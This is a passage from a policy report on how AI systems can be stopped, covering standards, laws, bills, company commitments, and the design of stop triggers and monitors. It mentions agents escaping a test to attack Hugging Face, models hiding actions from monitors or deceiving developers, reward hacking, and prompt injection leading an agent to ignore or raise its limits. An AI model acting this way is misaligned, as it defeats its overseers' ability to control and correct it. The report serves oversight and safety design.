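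Publishing standards faster can delay corrections to them. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an exceptional procedure that can skip the final vote after a positive enquiry, in which case comments from the enquiry are addressed only in the next version. If the two bodies used this procedure for the oversight draft, objections to its missing restart conditions would have to wait for a second edition. Outsiders also have difficulty following the work. On 27 November 2026, the EU's complaints body called for more openness, in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

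An international counterpart, ISO/IEC 42105, is also in development. Its public enquiry, recorded in DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), closed in February 2026. The title indicates that the standard will offer guidance, so the finished version would probably still let companies choose their own limits.

### American work on agents

The United States has no equivalent rule that AI systems meeting a technical standard are presumed to comply with the law. In February 2026 NIST launched a programme for agents, described in *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). It has three parts: voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on security and identity. NIST invited comments on agent security until 9 March and on a paper about agents' identity and authorisation until 2 April.

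None of the three parts mentions shutting an agent down. The work on identity is still relevant, because a company can revoke an agent's access only if it knows which credentials belong to that agent. If the purchasing agent shares a login with the finance department, revoking it cuts off both. NIST was still working out the principles in October, when Booth (2026) published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in a series on the subject.

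NIST's most direct guidance on stopping came out the same month, outside the initiative's original plan. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, lists ten voluntary practices for highly capable agents. They include checking that monitors work, keeping evidence, shutting down undesired activity, verifying containment before the agent resumes, and coordinating with affected parties, which would have mattered to Hugging Face in July.

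The practices are primarily for organisations that train or test such agents, though the agencies say they may also apply to deployers. Their definition of a control incident covers significant actions that break the operator's controls only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed them. If a fraudster's web page instructed the purchasing agent to buy worthless parts, the purchase would fall outside the definition. The company would still need to stop it as quickly as a control incident, so its own stop conditions should depend on what the agent does, regardless of who prompted it.

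### Limits in a text file

Developers have also made informal proposals. KILLSWITCH.md's *AI Agent Emergency Stop Protocol* (2026) is a template for a plain text file kept in the same folder as an agent's code. Unlike the official documents, it includes numbers. The sample sets cost limits of $50 and $200 a day and a ceiling of 100,000 tokens (small units of text) a minute. Its other triggers are an error rate of 25% and five failures in a row.

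The file also lists forbidden actions, such as deleting a database or sending bulk email. It defines three levels of response: slow down, pause and notify someone, and stop completely while saving the system's state. Engineers and auditors can read the same short page, and version control tracks changes to the limits along with changes to the code.

These triggers suit a program that gets stuck and keeps retrying. They suit the purchasing agent less well, because an order for ten times too many filters produces no error if the supplier accepts it. The cost limit might catch the order, but only if the limit covers goods as well as computing charges. A $200 daily limit that covered both would probably halt normal buying within minutes.

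The more serious problem is that the limits work only if the agent reads the file correctly when it starts and then obeys it. The model can misread a spending limit just as it can misread a stock figure. Instructions on a malicious web page might cause it to ignore the file, and an agent with permission to edit its own folder could raise the limits. The AI Act's Recital 73, by contrast, describes built-in constraints that the system cannot override.

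This is simple to fix because ordinary software can read the file's format. The controlling program could load the limits, count orders and costs itself, and cut off access when a limit is passed, with the file stored where the model cannot change it. The file would then only need to document the limits. The format may not be maintained, however, because its publisher is offering the web address for sale.

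### Which elements each document covers

A drafter can take much of a specification from these sources, including states and handovers from TS 8200, tests from IEEE 7009, and preserved evidence and restart criteria from MANAGE 2.4. The drafter still has to set the trigger levels, choose the stop sites and work out most of the order of steps, because these depend on how the system is built and whom it can harm.

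In the table, "yes" means the document addresses the element directly, and "partly" means it mentions the element briefly or covers only part of it. A dash means the element does not appear in the document's public text, scope or contents list, though the full text may mention it. The 42001 column covers only Annex B.6.2.7.

| Element | TS 8200 | 42001 | MANAGE 2.4 | IEEE 7009 | prEN 18229-3 (draft) | US key practices | KILLSWITCH.md |
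|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Partly | Partly | Partly | — | — | Partly | Partly |
| Stop conditions | Partly | Partly | Yes | — | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Graded responses | — | Partly | Partly | — | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Stop sites | Yes | — | Partly | — | — | — | — |
| Order of steps | Partly | — | — | — | — | Partly | Partly |
| Safe state and fallback | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | — | Partly |
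| Authority and authentication | Partly | — | Partly | — | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Records | Partly | Partly | Yes | — | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Tests and metrics | Yes | — | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | — |
| Restart conditions | — | — | Yes | — | — | Yes | Partly |

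## What laws, bills and company commitments require

Few laws require anyone to stop an AI system. Perez surveyed forty instruments, including statutes, international declarations, technical standards and companies' own policies. Seven contain a binding stop requirement, but only three of those requirements apply to an AI system in operation: those in the EU's AI Act, Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. The other four apply to something related to the system, such as a licence to use it.

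The figure of seven out of forty slightly understates how much the law requires. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, so alike that Perez gives them a single row. Of the resulting 28 rows, twelve are international texts, standards or company policies, most of which could never have bound anyone. The other sixteen rows are national or regional, and seven of them contain a binding stop.

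| Instrument | Who acts | Ground for acting | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act | Overseer, deployer, provider, national authority or Commission | Differs by article | The system, its use or its sale |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Head of any central agency, by request | Imminent harm to life or body | The system |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developer, provider or state agency | A serious incident | The system or its sale |
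| Korea, Framework Act on AI | Science minister | A finding that the operator broke a safety duty | The violation, which may mean the service |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Provider or regulator | Illegal content, or refusal to correct a violation | The content or the service |
| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | Provider or regulator | A major security threat, or refusal to correct a violation | The service |
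| California, AI Transparency Act | The company that licensed out the system | The licensee disabled its labelling of AI-made content | The licensee's use |

Perez also left out laws on activities that existed before AI. In Texas, for example, a state agency must suspend, revoke or restrict the authorisation of an automated vehicle that isn't in safe operating condition. Anyone drafting a stop specification for a vehicle, a medical device or a bank should look at that industry's rules first.

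### The layers of the EU's AI Act

The purchasing agent probably isn't a high-risk system under the AI Act, but a system that ranks job applicants is, so suppose the company also uses one of those.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to build the ranking system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state, which the Act does not define. The provider must document the oversight measures before selling the system and explain them in the instructions for use, but no public authority may press the button or order anyone else to.

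Under Article 26(5), the company itself must suspend use of the system if it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. This is the closest the Act comes to a stop condition for a deployer. However, the company monitors the system on the basis of instructions the provider writes. If no applicant over fifty had reached an interview in months, that would surely be reason enough to suspend a hiring system, but the company may never have counted interviews by age unless the instructions mention it.

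Article 20 requires a provider to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall its system if it has reason to think the system breaches the Act. The duty depends on a breach of the law, so harm is neither necessary nor sufficient to trigger it.

Articles 79 to 83 set out the powers of national authorities. An authority that finds a system in breach and presenting a risk must order the operator to bring it into compliance, withdraw it or recall it, and must act itself if the operator fails to. Article 82 extends this to high-risk systems that comply with the rules but still present a risk, and Article 83 covers formal faults such as missing technical documents. The Act's definition of recall includes taking a system out of service or disabling its use, so these powers can apply to a running system. They are slow, however. Article 79 lets the authority allow up to fifteen working days for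 corrective action, and an agent placing 40 orders a minute around the clock would place about 1.2 million orders in that time.

Article 93 gives the European Commission a different power over general-purpose models, which companies use to build systems like the purchasing agent. The Commission can request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

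The Act does little to coordinate the layers. It sets the order in which the parties must tell one another about a problem, but not the order in which they must act, and it doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. Article 25 can even move duties away from the party best able to carry them out. If the company substantially modified the ranking system or sold it under its own name, it would legally become the provider. The firm that built the system would then have to cooperate with the company and give it technical access, mostly to help it prove that the system complies with the Act.

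The amendments also changed the dates. Perez gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Articles 82 and 83 in the original text. The European Parliament's researchers expect the amended law to apply in full only in 2028, so the requirements for a stop button and the deployer's duty to suspend may not apply to every high-risk system until then. A drafter needs to check the amended text article by article.

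### Korea, Vietnam and China

Korea has the clearest emergency trigger of the seven. Under Article 60 of its Informatization Act, the head of any central government agency may ask a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown when this is necessary "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to, and the company doesn't get to decide whether the danger is real. The power doesn't cover financial harm, such as an agent bankrupting its suppliers.

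Korea's science minister may only recommend that companies build a shutdown mechanism, so a company that ignored the recommendation could later receive a binding request that it has no means of carrying out. It might then cite that inability as good cause for not complying. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole central government, with no dedicated body to exercise it, could meet a real emergency. Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, funds research into how to implement the emergency shutdown, which suggests that the method is still unsettled. The Act's own power to order a halt applies only after an investigation has found a violation.

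Vietnam's AI law, in force since 1 March 2026, divides responsibility for serious incidents more completely. Article 12 requires developers and providers to fix, temporarily suspend or recall the system, and to notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record the incident, report it and help put it right. State agencies may order a suspension when necessary, whether or not the company has failed to act.

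Article 12 is triggered by an incident, but Article 35 also allows preventive action against systems that were already running when the law took effect. The authority may have such a system suspended or terminated if it determines that there is a risk of serious harm. This power applies during a transition period of twelve months, or eighteen in healthcare, education and finance, so it appears to lapse during 2027.

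China's rules grew out of its control of information. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it. Regulators may suspend the whole service if the provider refuses to make corrections or the circumstances are serious. The 2026 measures on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, go somewhat further. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit the service's functions or stop providing it, and must keep the relevant records. It must also set security requirements in advance for ending the service, and warn users before ending it. The maximum fine under the 2026 measures is 200,000 yuan, which applies only where a violation has harmed someone's life or health. That sum is small for a large company, so an order to stop the service is the more serious penalty.

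### American law in force

The United States has no federal law on stopping AI systems. Executive Order 14,409, from June 2026, sets up a voluntary scheme that gives the government early access to new models, and states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing under that scheme. When the government forced a halt involving two Anthropic models that month, it had to use export controls. In September the president and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommends four layers of controls and audits but has no provision on halting a system.

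State laws mostly require reports. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, whose current version takes effect on 1 January 2027, require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Neither law gives that authority the power to stop the model.

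California's AI Transparency Act requires a company to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has altered the company's AI system so that it can no longer label AI-made content. The licensee must then stop using the system.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The terms below come from the draft that Lieu's office published, which is dated 13 July.

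The bill would apply to a company that runs a covered AI system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A system is covered if its development used more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA, would update these definitions every year.

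The bill would not cover the purchasing agent's company, because the company does not offer AI to anyone. It might cover the company's model provider, although Bhargava, interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, called the threshold "very, very high" and expected few companies to reach it. A developer that only published its model for download might also not be covered, but the Secretary would have to consider how developers release their models when updating the definitions.

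A covered company would need the technical ability to stop the model from producing output, terminate users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), also describes throttling as a required capability. The draft, however, only requires the Secretary to consider mandating throttling, along with disabling single capabilities and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also weigh the risk that such a measure would disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill therefore makes graded responses likely but does not guarantee them.

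The company would have fifteen days to report a covered incident, which means any of the following:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
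- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The Secretary could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown, after determining that an incident has occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve telemetry (the system's operating data) and the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The Secretary would then verify this by audit, inspection or other forensic review, and report to Congress. This verification is an advance on the seven binding instruments, none of which requires anyone to check that a system has stopped.

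The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for orders.

The bill would fine companies up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for violations of its emergency provisions, with 30 days to correct minor or technical violations. The higher fine would be ruinous for a company that earned $500 million a year from its system, or about $1.4 million a day. A company that earned $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to comply. But the bill also lets the Secretary refer a violation to the Attorney General, who could seek a court order.

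### Two limits of the bill

Perez objects that the emergency power applies to completed incidents and not to imminent harm. This is true of the grounds based on deaths and financial damage. If a system has caused $60 million of damage and is heading for $200 million, the Secretary has to wait for the total to pass $100 million or find another ground. The objection applies less to the other grounds. A system that hides an action from its monitors, for example, has already caused a covered incident, even if nobody has been hurt.

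Loss of control may be too broad a ground for an order. Read literally, it could cover an agent that misunderstood its instructions and started filling the warehouse with air filters. An order would have to be proportionate to the incident, which should rule out a national shutdown in such a case, but the company would have to comply before it could contest the order.

The bill also excludes anything that happens during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave in a controlled environment) "or other structured testing". A developer that provokes a model into sabotage to learn how to prevent it should not receive a shutdown order as a result.

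But the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 also began as a test. The Secretary could argue that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents reached the open internet, while OpenAI could reply that the agents were still part of "other structured testing", a term the draft doesn't define. The draft could settle this by ending the exclusion as soon as a system acts outside its test environment. Even then, the bill might miss such a case, because it covers technology that a company makes available to others, and a model still under internal test may not qualify. And until OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, the Secretary would not have known which company to send an order to.

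The House referred the bill to a subcommittee on cybersecurity. In November, Feldgoise and colleagues still listed it among policymakers' proposals. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

### Other bills, an order and a refusal

| Proposal | Who would decide on a halt | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | The developer, on conditions set in advance | Vetoed in September 2024 |
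| AI Kill Switch Act, House | The Secretary of Homeland Security, once an incident has occurred | In subcommittee |
| AI Emergency Button Act, Senate | The developer | Failed to win fast passage in September 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A court, at the government's request | Leaked in October 2026 |

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, covering the training run, the model and every derivative under the developer's control. Developers would have had to state in advance when they would use it and consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill would also have required operators of computing clusters to have a shutdown capability in specified circumstances, which the AI Kill Switch Act does not. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Two years later, on 18 September 2026, he issued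 Executive Order N-9-26 to advance the creation of an AI kill switch. A governor's order can direct state agencies, but a lasting duty on developers would normally need a statute.

On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to advance the AI Emergency Button Act, which is probably S. 5417. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), the bill would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and leave the developer to decide when to use it. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected, and a single objection is enough to defeat such a request. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks instead, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

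The setback was expected. Stanciuc (2026) had reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators did not expect any of three current AI bills to advance. Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to legislate before November's elections was essentially gone.

Under Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A judge would therefore examine the evidence before the halt, whereas under the AI Kill Switch Act a court reviews the halt afterwards. Because the test is imminent risk, the government could also act before a disaster had begun. But the process would work poorly against a fast-acting agent unless a judge could rule within hours, and it is hard to prove that a catastrophe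 is imminent when the developer holds most of the evidence.

*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that in September the British government rejected calls for a kill switch. A British regulator could still have a British bank cut off a faulty agent's access to its payment system, wherever the model came from. The headline's objection, that superintelligent systems built in the United States would overrun Britain regardless, may be right, but it concerns the most extreme case.

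### Should governments be able to order a stop?

The argument for giving regulators the power to intervene is that companies may not bear all the losses their systems cause, so a regulator who counted everyone's losses would act sooner. Most existing laws leave the company to judge the risk. In Perez's survey, only Korea's emergency power and Vietnam's transitional power rely on a risk assessment by someone other than the regulated company.

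Perez therefore proposes emergency orders against serious and imminent harm, issued to the firms that supply an agent's infrastructure, such as computing providers and hosting services. Each order would name the activity to be stopped, limit disruption to other users and give reasons. It would expire after a short period unless the authority showed again that it was necessary. Those affected would get a prompt review.

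Critics fear that officials would abuse a statutory power to stop AI models. They have some grounds, since the government gave little explanation for the order behind the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models. But that order also weakens the case against a dedicated statute, because the government stopped the models without one, using a power designed for exports. Such a law could at least require reasons and a deadline, though it would restrain officials only if it also barred them from using export controls to stop models.

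Critics fairly complain that several of the proposals are vague. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The revenue and computing thresholds in the AI Kill Switch Act mostly exclude such software, at least when a hospital writes it for itself. But they don't resolve the objection in the commentary *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, where Frazier and Lisa Klaassen (2026) find it dangerously unclear who would use a switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The bill's broad loss-of-control ground supports their objection.

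A halt can also hurt bystanders. Feldgoise and colleagues note that broader interventions may cause more collateral disruption, and they advise officials to look for the least disruptive way to end the incident. If the government ordered the purchasing agent's provider to shut its model down, the company would stop receiving parts because of another customer's agent. Suspending only the offending account would avoid this. The AI Kill Switch Act permits either measure, but its proportionality requirement should favour the narrower one.

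A critic named Marlin told Computer Weekly that a shutdown button at every major AI company would attract anyone who wanted to steal it, forge a shutdown order or demand a ransom. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article by Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen, dismisses the scenarios behind the bill as science fiction. It appeared nine days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which makes that dismissal less convincing. Marlin's warning is stronger, and it supports verifying every order and limiting what each switch can shut down.

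Some doubt that an order would work at all. Marlin noted that criminals can run open or foreign copies of a model that no American order can reach. DW, the German broadcaster, observed that even with the bill in force, the government would depend on private companies' cooperation. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that neither federal nor state authorities could cut the electricity both quickly and lawfully, and that backup generators might keep the system running anyway. They criticised current proposals for settling who should decide on a halt but neglecting how to carry it out.

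These objections are reasons not to rely solely on a government power to order shutdowns. They are much weaker as objections to having such a power over commercial systems on known servers, where the provider can act in minutes and the main question is whether it is willing to. For those cases, a narrow, temporary power seems worth having if the government must give reasons for its orders and they are reviewed quickly. Present evidence does not seem to justify an open-ended power to shut down any advanced model.

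### What AI companies promise

Without a law, the public depends on developers' promises, and the main ones concern models that are not yet running. The comparison below uses the versions of these promises that Perez examined in early October 2026.

| Company policy | Commitment | Covers a model already running? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Delay development and deployment as needed, in two of three scenarios about competitors | No stated procedure |
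| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Halt further development at a "Critical" capability level until it has specified adequate safeguards | No |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Withhold deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable | No |

OpenAI applied its policy in August 2026, when it reported it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but it continued development. This may have been sensible, but an outsider who had read "halt further development" would probably have expected a stronger response.

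Anthropic disclosed the same month that it had twice delayed its development earlier in the year. In February it rolled back part of a model's training after finding that the model was exploiting flaws in its scoring, and in April it froze some of its training environments. It announced neither at the time. Companies evidently do halt work voluntarily, but outsiders cannot check this practice when they learn about it months later.

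Each developer also judges for itself whether it has reached its limit. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that this could become difficult once AI systems can automate research, because they may carry out much of the analysis behind a risk assessment while also being able to obscure the evidence. The policy says such analyses should meet very high evidentiary standards. Perez reasonably considers this a poor response, since a system that can hide evidence might also produce evidence that looks excellent.

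Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard is closer to what a deployer needs. It requires Microsoft's developers to describe how they would roll a system back or turn features off, and how long each step would take to reach every endpoint. That is close to a published halt time, although the standard presupposes the ability to stop a system and does not require anyone to build it. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models does cover models already on the market. Signatories commit to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its systemic risks are no longer acceptable, but they decide for themselves whether the risks are acceptable.

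None of these laws, bills or commitments gives the company using the purchasing agent a right to have it stopped. The company can get that right by contract, and TechTarget reports that some companies already add terms resembling a kill switch to their agreements with AI vendors. A useful clause would require the provider to block the company's account within, say, two minutes of an authenticated call from the duty manager. Another could require the provider to warn the company before halting the model for its own reasons, so that a human buyer has time to take over the essential orders.

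## Choosing the conditions that trigger a stop

Even with that clause in the contract, the duty manager has to know when to call. Stop conditions come in roughly six kinds, and the purchasing agent needs one of each because each kind misses harms that another would catch.

| Kind of trigger | For the purchasing agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | The agent tries to change a supplier's bank details | Covers only acts that somebody foresaw |
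| Ceiling | Orders for an item pass three times its normal weekly use | Permits any harm below the ceiling |
| Statistical threshold | The share of faulty orders stays above its usual level for several days | Reacts slowly, and sometimes to chance |
| Loss of monitoring | The order counter sends no reading for a minute | Halts a healthy agent when only the monitor has failed |
| Report from an affected person | A supplier or warehouse clerk questions an order | Depends on someone noticing, and a rival could abuse it |
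| Outside order | A court, a regulator or the bank tells the company to stop | May arrive late or without reasons |

### Forbidden acts

If the agent never has a legitimate reason to change a supplier's bank details, one attempt is enough reason to halt it, and nobody needs to estimate a probability. The controlling program can also refuse the request before any money moves. Similarly, the AI Kill Switch Act counts any interference with a shutdown instruction as a covered incident.

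The check that triggers a stop has to run outside the model. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes tests in which several models refused a malicious request in writing but later acted on it, often starting with steps such as inspecting files. Most of the refusals correctly identified the request as unsafe, but the surrounding software did not treat a refusal as final, so the agent kept planning. The controlling program should therefore end the task when the model refuses it, and block forbidden actions regardless of what the model has written.

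Some harms come from combining actions that are each permitted. The purchasing agent is allowed to read one supplier's confidential prices and to email another supplier, but doing both in one task could leak the prices. A rule could block outside email for the rest of any task in which the agent has opened a confidential price list. This would also block harmless emails, which a buyer would then have to approve.

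### Ceilings and the Knight Capital failure

Companies can set ceilings on spending, on actions per minute or on the use of resources such as electricity. A ceiling works even when nobody knows what has gone wrong. An order for ten times too many filters exceeds the limit whether the model misread a stock figure, a fraudster planted an instruction or an engineer made a mistake.

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had a ceiling, but reaching it did not trigger anything, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm.

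Knight's automated router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. In July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code once had a stop condition, a counter that ended the process when the customer's order was complete. Knight moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 and never retested the old code.

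On 1 August, 212 customer orders activated the old code, which kept sending out new orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It lost over $460 million, or more than $10 million a minute.

The first warnings came at about 8:01, before the market opened at 9:30, when an internal system began sending staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Power Peg was the old code. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades that the system could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

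Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system from the market, so its engineers tried to repair the router while it traded. In one attempt they removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which then began running the old code as well.

Several simple triggers could have prevented most of the loss. The router could have compared the orders it sent with those it received and halted when they diverged. The $2 million limit would have acted almost at once if Knight had linked it to the router, because the firm accumulated about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. The emails were the earliest chance to intervene, and the SEC concluded that a procedure for monitoring them could have prevented the whole event. Knight already had an automatic halt for certain strategies of a single trading group.

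Prices moved by more than 10% in 37 stocks in which Knight made over half the trades, so other investors got worse or better prices than they otherwise would have. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule on brokers' access to markets.

Anyone who sets a ceiling should allow for the halt time, because the total damage is the ceiling plus whatever goes out before the halt takes effect. For the purchasing agent, a two-minute halt time means 80 more orders. But a very low ceiling would halt the agent whenever the factory stocked up for a busy season. The largest legitimate order in past records is a reasonable starting point.

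### When most alarms are false

A fraudulent invoice can be for an ordinary amount, so a spending ceiling won't catch it. The company might therefore use a monitor, often a second AI model, to check each of the agent's runs for signs of trouble. A run is one complete task, such as restocking a single item.

Suppose the monitor flags 95% of harmful runs (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). If one run in 10,000 is harmful, a million runs include 100 harmful ones, and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless runs, so only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or about 0.9%, are correct.

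If a monitor has sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, and a share b of runs are harmful, the probability that an alarm is right is sb / (sb + f(1 − b)). When harm is rare, f affects this probability far more than s does.

| Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 49% |

With the earlier figures of $50,000 for a halt and $2 million at stake, the stopping rule justifies halting the agent automatically only if the alarm is right more than 2.5% of the time. Such an alarm is right 0.9% of the time, so halting on it would prevent about $19,000 of harm on average, less than the halt costs. Staff would also see about 105 false alarms for every true one, and would probably soon stop taking them seriously. If the harm at stake were $20 million, however, the threshold would fall to 0.25%, and the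 same alarm would justify an immediate halt.

The alarm is still informative because it raises the probability of harm 94-fold, from 0.01% to 0.94%. It can justify a response that is cheaper than a halt. If holding one run for ten minutes costs $100, the hold is worthwhile whenever the probability of harm is above 0.005%. A second check can then examine only the runs on hold.

If the second check confirms 90% of the harmful runs the monitor flags and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones, it would confirm about 86 harmful runs and 500 harmless ones. A run flagged by both would then be harmful about 15% of the time, well above the 2.5% threshold. The second check would also add some delay and increase the number of missed harmful runs from five to about 14 per million runs.

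This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both are language models reading the same invoice, a hidden instruction that fools one may fool the other. The second check should therefore use different evidence, such as a call to the supplier or the warehouse's delivery records.

A two-stage check also requires that the action can wait for review. Knight's router could have lost another $100 million during a ten-minute review. When harm happens that fast, the halt should be automatic and use a trigger that rarely misfires, such as a ceiling far above normal use.

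### Catching slow drift

Some failures build up gradually. The purchasing agent might order slightly wrong quantities after a supplier changes its catalogue, then make more of these errors as other suppliers change theirs. A daily limit can miss this because no single day exceeds it.

A cumulative sum, which factories have long used for quality control, adds up small excesses. Each day, the company takes the share of faulty orders and subtracts the normal level (the baseline) and a small allowance for ordinary variation (the slack). It adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero, so the new total is max(0, old total + today's rate − baseline − slack). The trigger fires when the total reaches a set threshold.

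The following example uses a baseline of 1%, a slack of 0.5 and a threshold of 3.

| Day | Faulty orders | Rate minus 1.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1% | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2% | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2% | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2% | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3% | +1.5 | 3.0 (stop) |

The trigger fires on day six. A daily limit of 4% would never have fired, because the worst day reached only 3%.

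The settings depend on what the company decides to tolerate. With this slack, an error rate of 1.5% could continue forever without raising the total. The baseline must also stay fixed until someone deliberately changes it. If software recalculated it each week from recent orders, the drift would gradually become part of the baseline.

The sample size also matters. If staff check 100 orders a day, they would find 11 faulty orders in these six days instead of the expected six, and chance alone would produce 11 or more about 4% of the time. That is a good reason to slow the agent down and investigate, but perhaps not to shut it down.

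### Predicting a violation before it happens

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tried to raise an alarm before harm occurs. They focused on runs where each step looks acceptable but the sequence does not, such as when an agent reads confidential data, summarises it and emails the summary outside the company.

Researchers wrote 40 simulated office tasks, ten each in data handling, system administration, communication and code debugging. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet attempted each task several times, for 357 recorded runs in total. After every step, a classifier recorded the most sensitive data the agent had seen, the most powerful kind of tool it had used, and whether its actions were reversible. Fixed rules used these records to assign one of five levels, from safe to violated.

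Dhodapkar and Pishori used 285 of the runs to build a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. It estimates how likely an agent at each level is to move to another level at the next step. Repeating the calculation gives the probability of a violation within a number of steps, such as five, and the monitor raises an alarm when that probability is too high. In communication tasks, an agent at the second-lowest level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps, while in system administration and debugging the chance stayed below 5% at every level.

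On the remaining 72 runs, the monitor caught 94.7% of violations, an average of 3.7 steps before they happened, and flagged 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of violations and flagged 38.2% of the safe runs.

A much cruder rule would have done about as well as this method. All 100 communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only six of the other 157 did. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run at the start would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). The experiment therefore gives little evidence that following an agent's steps predicts violations much better than knowing what kind of task it has.

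The definition of a violation was also broad. An agent that read sensitive data and then sent an email counted as leaking, even if it had removed everything sensitive first. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may have inflated the violation rate for communication tasks.

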